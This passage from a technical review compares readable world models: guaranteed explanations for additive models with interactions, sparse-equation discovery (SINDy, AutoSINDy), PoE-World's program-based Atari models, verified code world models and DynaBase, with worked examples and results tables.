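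Refaeli and colleagues use an example with three inputs to show what causes the trouble. Each input is 0 or 1, and the score is f12(x1, x2) + f23(x2, x3). The current values are x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. If x1 and x3 stay fixed, the possible scores are:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f12 | −2 | 3 |
| f23 | 3 | −2 |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x1 and x3 guarantees a positive verdict, because the score is then positive whether x2 is 0 or 1. But adding the worst value of each term, −2, gives −4, which would require x2 to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Box bounds on the rotation fail in the same way, by combining extremes that cannot occur together.

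The paper's first solution accepts this pessimism. A set of inputs is "strongly sufficient" if fixing them guarantees the verdict even when terms that share an input can use different values for it. The set of x1 and x3 fails this stricter test. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though a smaller sufficient set may exist.

Under the stricter definition, a program can analyse each term separately. For every combination of inputs that it could release in a term, it finds how far the term could move the score towards the opposite verdict. With 12 inputs and all 66 pairs, there are 210 of these amounts. An optimisation program then finds the smallest set of inputs to fix that keeps the total possible movement within the margin. Since the verifier gives only a range for each amount, the program solves an optimistic and a pessimistic version and narrows the ranges until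 both give explanations of the same size. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the model.

The optimisation program can also guarantee that a prediction neither rises nor falls by as much as δ, which suits a world model. No single ranking of the inputs works for both limits when one input can raise the prediction a lot but lower it only a little, and another does the opposite.

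The second solution keeps the ordinary definition but requires the interactions to be sparse. The program puts two inputs in the same group if a chain of shared terms connects them, and treats each group as one large term. No two groups share an input, so the stricter test and the ordinary one give the same result. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, not with the total number of inputs.

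The size of the groups depends on how the interacting pairs connect, not just on how many there are. Six separate pairs among 12 inputs form six groups of two, but 11 pairs in a chain connect all 12 into one group. In Mountain Car, the wall makes position interact with velocity, and the speed limit makes velocity interact with the action. All three inputs are therefore in one group, so grouping saves nothing.

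### The cost of interactions in practice

Refaeli and colleagues tested both solutions on nine datasets against the same two kinds of one-at-a-time method. On models with all pairs, the strict version was the fastest on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. On the home-equity loans, it fixed 38 per cent of the inputs on average, compared with 72 and 78 per cent for the other methods. On two small datasets where exhaustive search was possible, the strict version's explanations were about a quarter to a third larger than the minimum.

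On models with sparse pairs, the grouping method found the smallest explanations on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. The theory guarantees that it finds the smallest explanations if the program runs to completion.

Interactions still made proofs much slower. For three of the datasets, the table shows the accuracy of each model and the average time to explain one prediction:

| Dataset | Curves only | All pairs | Sparse pairs |
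|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 86.2%, 6 s | 88.9%, 72 s | 87.8%, 50 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.5%, 4 s | 67.4%, 26 s | 68.0%, 40 s |
| Heart disease | 85.2%, 1 s | 85.2%, 131 s | 85.2%, 183 s |

Adding pairs raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, with no gain on the heart data, and made explanations about 7 to 170 times slower to compute. Larger terms soon became impractical. A model of bicycle rentals with up to four inputs per term and groups of up to six was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than one with sparse pairs, but the program finished within an hour for only 32 per cent of cases.

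Whether real interactions are sparse enough depends on the system. Refaeli and colleagues trained unrestricted networks on two medical datasets, detected the strongest interactions and built additive models from those alone. The largest interactions involved only three or four inputs, and every proof finished in time. The additive models were about three percentage points less accurate than the networks. Interactions may be less sparse in mechanical systems, since a single collision can involve position, speed and force together.

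Most of these explanations guarantee the result only for slight changes in the released inputs. When the continuous inputs in the heart data could take any value in their recorded range, the strict method had to fix 61 per cent of the inputs on average, up from 29 per cent.

Nobody has yet tested these methods on a dynamics model, where the auditor also needs guarantees over many steps. The fast method for additive models cannot explain a ten-step prediction in terms of the starting state, because the combined prediction contains interactions and may link all the inputs into one group. Explaining each step separately avoids this, but each step's guarantee then depends on the range of states from the previous step. If the program represents those ranges as boxes, they can grow as they did in the rotation, until the last steps guarantee almost nothing.

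## How do other readable world models handle interactions?

Pairwise terms let an additive model represent interactions, but they give the auditor more graphs to read and make proofs slower. Other readable world models allow interactions from the start, through products in an equation, conditions in a program, or switching between simple systems as the state changes.

### Sparse equations

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a method that searches recorded data for short equations. Its name is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. The analyst writes down a library of candidate terms, such as x, x², xy and sin(x), and a regression looks for the few that together reproduce each variable's rate of change:

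dx/dt = w1 θ1 + w2 θ2 + … + wP θP

Each θ is a candidate term, and fitting sets most of the weights w to exactly zero. The model is a sum, like a GAM, but a single term can contain several inputs. However, the analyst has to choose the form of every term in advance, whereas a GAM learns the shape of its curves from the data.

Suppose a population of prey x and predators y, both counted in thousands, follows dx/dt = 2x − xy. SINDy would look for this equation as follows:

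1. Fit all the weights by least squares. With slightly noisy data, the result might be 0.05 + 1.94x − 0.03y + 0.02x² − 0.97xy + 0.01y².
2. Set every weight below a chosen threshold to zero. A threshold of 0.1 leaves only x and xy.
3. Refit the remaining weights, which might give 2.01x − 1.00xy. Repeat until no more terms drop out.

The auditor can read the interaction directly from the term xy, with no need for a logarithmic scale.

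The threshold needs care because the weights depend on the units. If the analyst counts animals individually instead of in thousands, the same law becomes 2x − 0.001xy, and a threshold of 0.1 deletes the interaction. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) recommends rescaling the candidate terms when their sizes differ greatly.

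Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

SINDy's library contained every product of x, y and z up to the fifth order, giving 56 candidate terms for each equation, or 168 in total. Seven of these appear in the true system. SINDy found the right seven, including the interactions xz and xy, with weights within 0.03 per cent of the true values.

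The analyst can turn such equations into a world model by adding the action to the library as another input. The candidates then include products of states and actions, so an action's effect can depend on the state even within one step. Li and colleagues describe controllers that plan with these models. However, the library grows quickly. Ten state variables and two actions give 455 candidates up to third order and 6,188 up to fifth order for each predicted variable.

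For very large systems, the analyst first has to compress the state. Brunton and colleagues simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder and reduced the 292,500 numbers describing the flow to the strengths of three flow patterns. The resulting equations are short, but each variable measures a pattern across the whole flow, so an auditor has to study the patterns before interpreting the equations.

### When the right term is missing

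SINDy can only select terms that are in its library. *AutoSINDy* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) tested what happens when a needed term is missing, using a Lorenz system with y·sin(x + z) added. The standard library contained sines of single variables but not of sums, so the regression substituted a combination of other terms. The typical result had 46 mathematical operations, compared with 15 in the true equations. Even so, 71 per cent of the fitted models explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the rates of change on a new trajectory, so a good score did not show that the equations were right.

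A larger library is less likely to lack the right term, but it also gives the regression more ways to fit noise. For a simple oscillator whose equations need three operations, a library of 50 terms typically produced equations with 92 operations. A reader would learn little from such a model, even though every term is explicit.

AutoSINDy builds the library from the data instead. A symbolic regression program proposes formulas for small random samples of the records. The method splits the formulas into terms and removes near-duplicates, and SINDy selects from the remaining terms. Across six simulated systems and several noise levels, 90 per cent of AutoSINDy's models passed the 99 per cent test, compared with 45 per cent for SINDy with the standard library.

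However, removing near-duplicates can also remove an interaction. One of the six systems contains velocity × cos(position). In the training data the position stays near zero, where the cosine is almost 1, so the term is almost equal to velocity alone. AutoSINDy kept velocity alone in 118 of 160 runs, and 117 of those models still passed the test. At a position of 1.5, the simpler term would be 14 times as large as the true one. Basiri and Nicholson note that only data with larger swings could distinguish the two terms.

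The fluid experiment had a similar problem. Its correct equations contain the product xz, where z describes a shift in the average flow. Once the flow has settled into a regular rhythm, z is proportional to x² + y², so xz looks the same as a combination of x³ and xy². When the training data covered only the settled flow, SINDy left out z and returned cubic terms. It found the right products when the data also included the flow before it settled. Curves and gates have the same ambiguity when the inputs move together, but it is easier to overlook in a formula that looks exact.

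Noise is another weakness, because basic SINDy needs rates of change. In Basiri and Nicholson's oscillator, 1 per cent measurement noise caused 45 per cent errors in the estimated rates. Some versions avoid this by fitting integrals, as GRADE does for additive models. An unrecorded variable is harder to deal with. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) applies SINDy to a three-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction. SINDy recovered the exact equations from clean data on all three variables, but with data on only two it could not reproduce the oscillation, even with terms up to the eighth order.

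Engineers can reduce these risks by supplying the terms they already know. The motion of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, involves many products of speeds and turning rates, and Li and colleagues say that standard SINDy cannot easily discover the full equations. Their tutorial fixes the terms that follow from the mechanics of rigid bodies and uses regression only to find the unknown forces and turning moments. An auditor can therefore check most of the interactions against a textbook, without flight data.

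### Many small programs

Collisions are easy to write as code, but smooth curves and polynomials fit them poorly. A single rule handles Mountain Car's left-hand wall by setting the velocity to zero if the next position would be below −1.2. This rule is exact for every position, velocity and action, whereas an additive model would need a three-way term.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) builds world models for two Atari video games from hundreds of small Python programs. A language model is given a short demonstration, generates possible reasons for what changed from one moment to the next, and writes each reason as a program. For example, one program states that if the player does nothing while standing on a conveyor belt, the player's horizontal velocity becomes −1. This rule contains an interaction between the player, the belt and the action, but it is only a few lines long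 and a person can read it.

The method turns each program into a probability distribution with a peak at the value it predicts. If a program's condition is not met, or it does not concern the quantity in question, all values are equally likely. PoE-World then multiplies the distributions ("PoE" stands for "product of experts"):

p(next observation | history) ∝ p1^θ1 × p2^θ2 × … × pm^θm

The weight θ of each program comes from fitting the recorded data, and the method deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

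log p = θ1 log p1 + θ2 log p2 + … + θm log pm + constant

PoE-World is therefore additive on a log scale, but it has one term per mechanism instead of one per input. A program whose condition is not met adds the same amount for every outcome, so it doesn't affect the prediction.

Suppose the player's velocity can be −1, 0 or 1. One program, with a weight of 1, gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and the other velocities 0.1 each. Another, with a weight of 2, gives −1 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for −1, 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for 0, and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give −1 a probability of 88 per cent. An auditor who reads only the first program would expect the player to stand still, so reading the programs one at a time is not enough when several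 apply at once.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues combined the model with a planner and tested it on Pong, a table-tennis game played to 21 points, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key. They also made a version of each game with more objects in a different arrangement. The Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means that the player got the key.

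| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

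PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses no world model, and WorldCoder is an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game. PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of practice. It was the only method to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge, but it lost badly at Pong, where PPO became much better with enough practice. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original Montezuma's Revenge and four of nine on the altered version, so the two scores of 100 make it look more reliable than it was.

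Much of that success came from rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as one where a player stands on a conveyor belt but their feet are not level with it. Without these rules, the planner succeeded in only two of nine attempts on each version. The rules hardly changed how often the model predicted the next frame exactly, which on the original game was 31 per cent of the time with them and 30 per cent without. As with additive models, one-step accuracy was a poor guide to how useful the model was for planning.

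The model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code, split into short programs. Reading them all takes a lot of work, but an auditor can correct or delete one program without rewriting the others. WorldCoder's program for the same game has fewer than 100 lines, but it wrongly predicts that the player can fly.

PoE-World learns from a list of objects with their positions and velocities, not from the screen image. The list comes from OCAtari, a tool that extracts it from the game's memory. OCAtari did not detect objects reliably enough, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for both games. They say that having to do this for every game made testing on the full Atari collection infeasible. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects touch, which many of the learned rules depend on. A robot has no game memory, so it would need a detector that works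 on camera images, and a person auditing the rules would have to audit the detector as well.

### Verified code

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a person describes the state, the actions and the rules in plain language, along with invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. A language model then writes a program that computes the next state. The system accepts the program if it has the right format and runs on a set of test states without breaking an invariant. A second language model can also review the program.

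The tests used three small simulated worlds, including a software project with a backlog of work, bugs and technical debt (shortcuts that cause trouble later). The accepted programs matched a hand-written reference exactly in all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly from the same rules made at least one error in every rollout. In the software project, a planner scored 7.5 with either the accepted program or the reference, while random actions scored 3.8.

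Schwoebel and colleagues say their checks do not prove that a "verified" program is equal to the true dynamics. When they used a weaker language model, the checks accepted every program it wrote, but none handled every case correctly. Similarly, in Djaffal and colleagues' simple games, nearly all the generated models ran, but few matched the reference. If the written rules are wrong, a program can follow them perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Schwoebel and colleagues' checks also do not cover how observations are turned into named variables.

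Schwoebel and colleagues also checked for errors by generating several programs from the same rules and looking for disagreements between them. This caught every error on their worlds, but they warn that it fails if all the programs misread an ambiguous rule the same way.

The programs were much less accurate without written rules. A language model given only 1,000 recorded transitions wrote programs that answered 43 per cent of the test questions correctly, and larger models did no better. The programs mostly missed a rule that increases the number of bugs by a quarter of the debt, rounded down. Schwoebel and colleagues call this rule an interaction, but on its own it only adds a step function of debt to the number of bugs, which a GAM could represent. The rule was hard to find because random actions rarely built up enough debt to reveal it. In another test, a program chose the actions that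 would best separate 108 candidate rules, and it always identified the right one, after 11 transitions on average. Random actions were never enough to identify two of the five hidden rules. Varied actions therefore matter as much for finding a rule in code as for separating two curves.

Rules that interact are also harder to write correctly. Accuracy was 100 per cent for worlds with four interacting rules, but fell to 53 per cent with eight and 15 per cent with 16. The test used a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, so the best current models can probably handle more interacting rules. Schwoebel and colleagues suggest writing one program per rule, as PoE-World does.

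### Switching between simple systems

DynaMix is a neural network that forecasts a system it has never seen from a short recording, without retraining. It combines several simple systems, called experts:

next state = w1 F1(state) + w2 F2(state) + … + wJ FJ(state)

Each expert F is almost linear. If the experts were exactly linear and their weights were constant, their weighted sum would be a single linear system with no interactions. The interactions arise because the weights depend on the current state and the recording, just as a gate that responds to speed can reverse the effect of a car's steering.

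Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix step by step and checked that its forecasts did not get worse. They made the experts fully linear, then replaced the network that sets the weights with linear functions. They counted two parts as still nonlinear at that point. One extracts features from the recording, and the other, attention, compares the current state with the recorded ones to decide which features to use.

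These parts could be simplified too. The feature extractor had only one linear layer, so the researchers merged it with the other weights. They replaced the attention with a search for the recorded state closest to the current one. With two further assumptions, that the model treats all directions in space alike and reproduces the recording exactly when it starts on it, the whole model becomes

next state = c⁺ + α (current state − c)

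Here c is the closest recorded state, c⁺ is the state that followed it in the recording, and α is a single number. Suppose the current state is 2.1 and the closest recorded state is 2.0, which was followed by 2.3. With α = 1.01, the prediction is 2.3 + 1.01 × 0.1 = 2.401. The search for the closest state is the only nonlinear part left.

DynaBase, a version with two fitted numbers, matched or beat much larger models on 54 test systems. The fitting method made a large difference. Fitting the numbers to one-step predictions mostly gave values of α below 1, which pull a rollout back towards the recording until it nearly repeats, whereas the test systems are chaotic and never repeat. Fitting to the long-term pattern of the motion gave values slightly above 1, which let nearby states drift apart as they do in the real systems.

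One number is easy to read, but it shows only how fast nearby states separate, not which variable affects which. As long as the closest recorded state stays the same, changing one variable has no effect on the others at the next step. Variables affect each other, including through interactions, only when the model switches to a different recorded state, so the auditor has to examine the recording, which had 2,000 time steps in the main tests. The auditor can trace any prediction to the record behind it, but the model contains no effect of speed or position to compare with physics.

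The model also depends heavily on what the recording covers. It copies the motion of the closest recorded state even when that state is far away, so if the recording never showed a car hitting the wall, the model would let the car drive through it. Hemmer and colleagues describe DynaBase as more of a research tool for now, and acknowledge that the simplification limits the kinds of system it can learn. DynaBase also has no input for an action, which a planner would need.

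### The four families compared

The sizes in the table's last column are not directly comparable, because some researchers tested control and others tested only forecasts or the detection of influences. They also gave their models very different amounts of prior knowledge. The quadcopter equations and the verified programs started from known rules, while the additive models and DynaBase learned mainly from recordings.

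| Family | Interactions allowed | What a person reads | Data or knowledge needed | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive models | None, or chosen pairs of inputs | Curves and heat maps | Records with named inputs and varied actions | 100 simulated genes, without actions; two outputs with a control input |
| Sparse equations | Any product or function in the library | Terms of an equation | Fairly clean records of every variable, and a library with the right terms | A simulated quadcopter with nine equations, partly supplied by the analyst |
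| Programs | Any condition or calculation that code can express | Short programs, or one longer one | A list of objects and a short demonstration, or written rules | Montezuma's Revenge as far as the key, in over 4,000 lines |
| Small gated systems | Any that arise from switching between experts or recorded states | A few numbers and the recording | A recording of the system to be predicted | A simulated system with ten variables, without actions |
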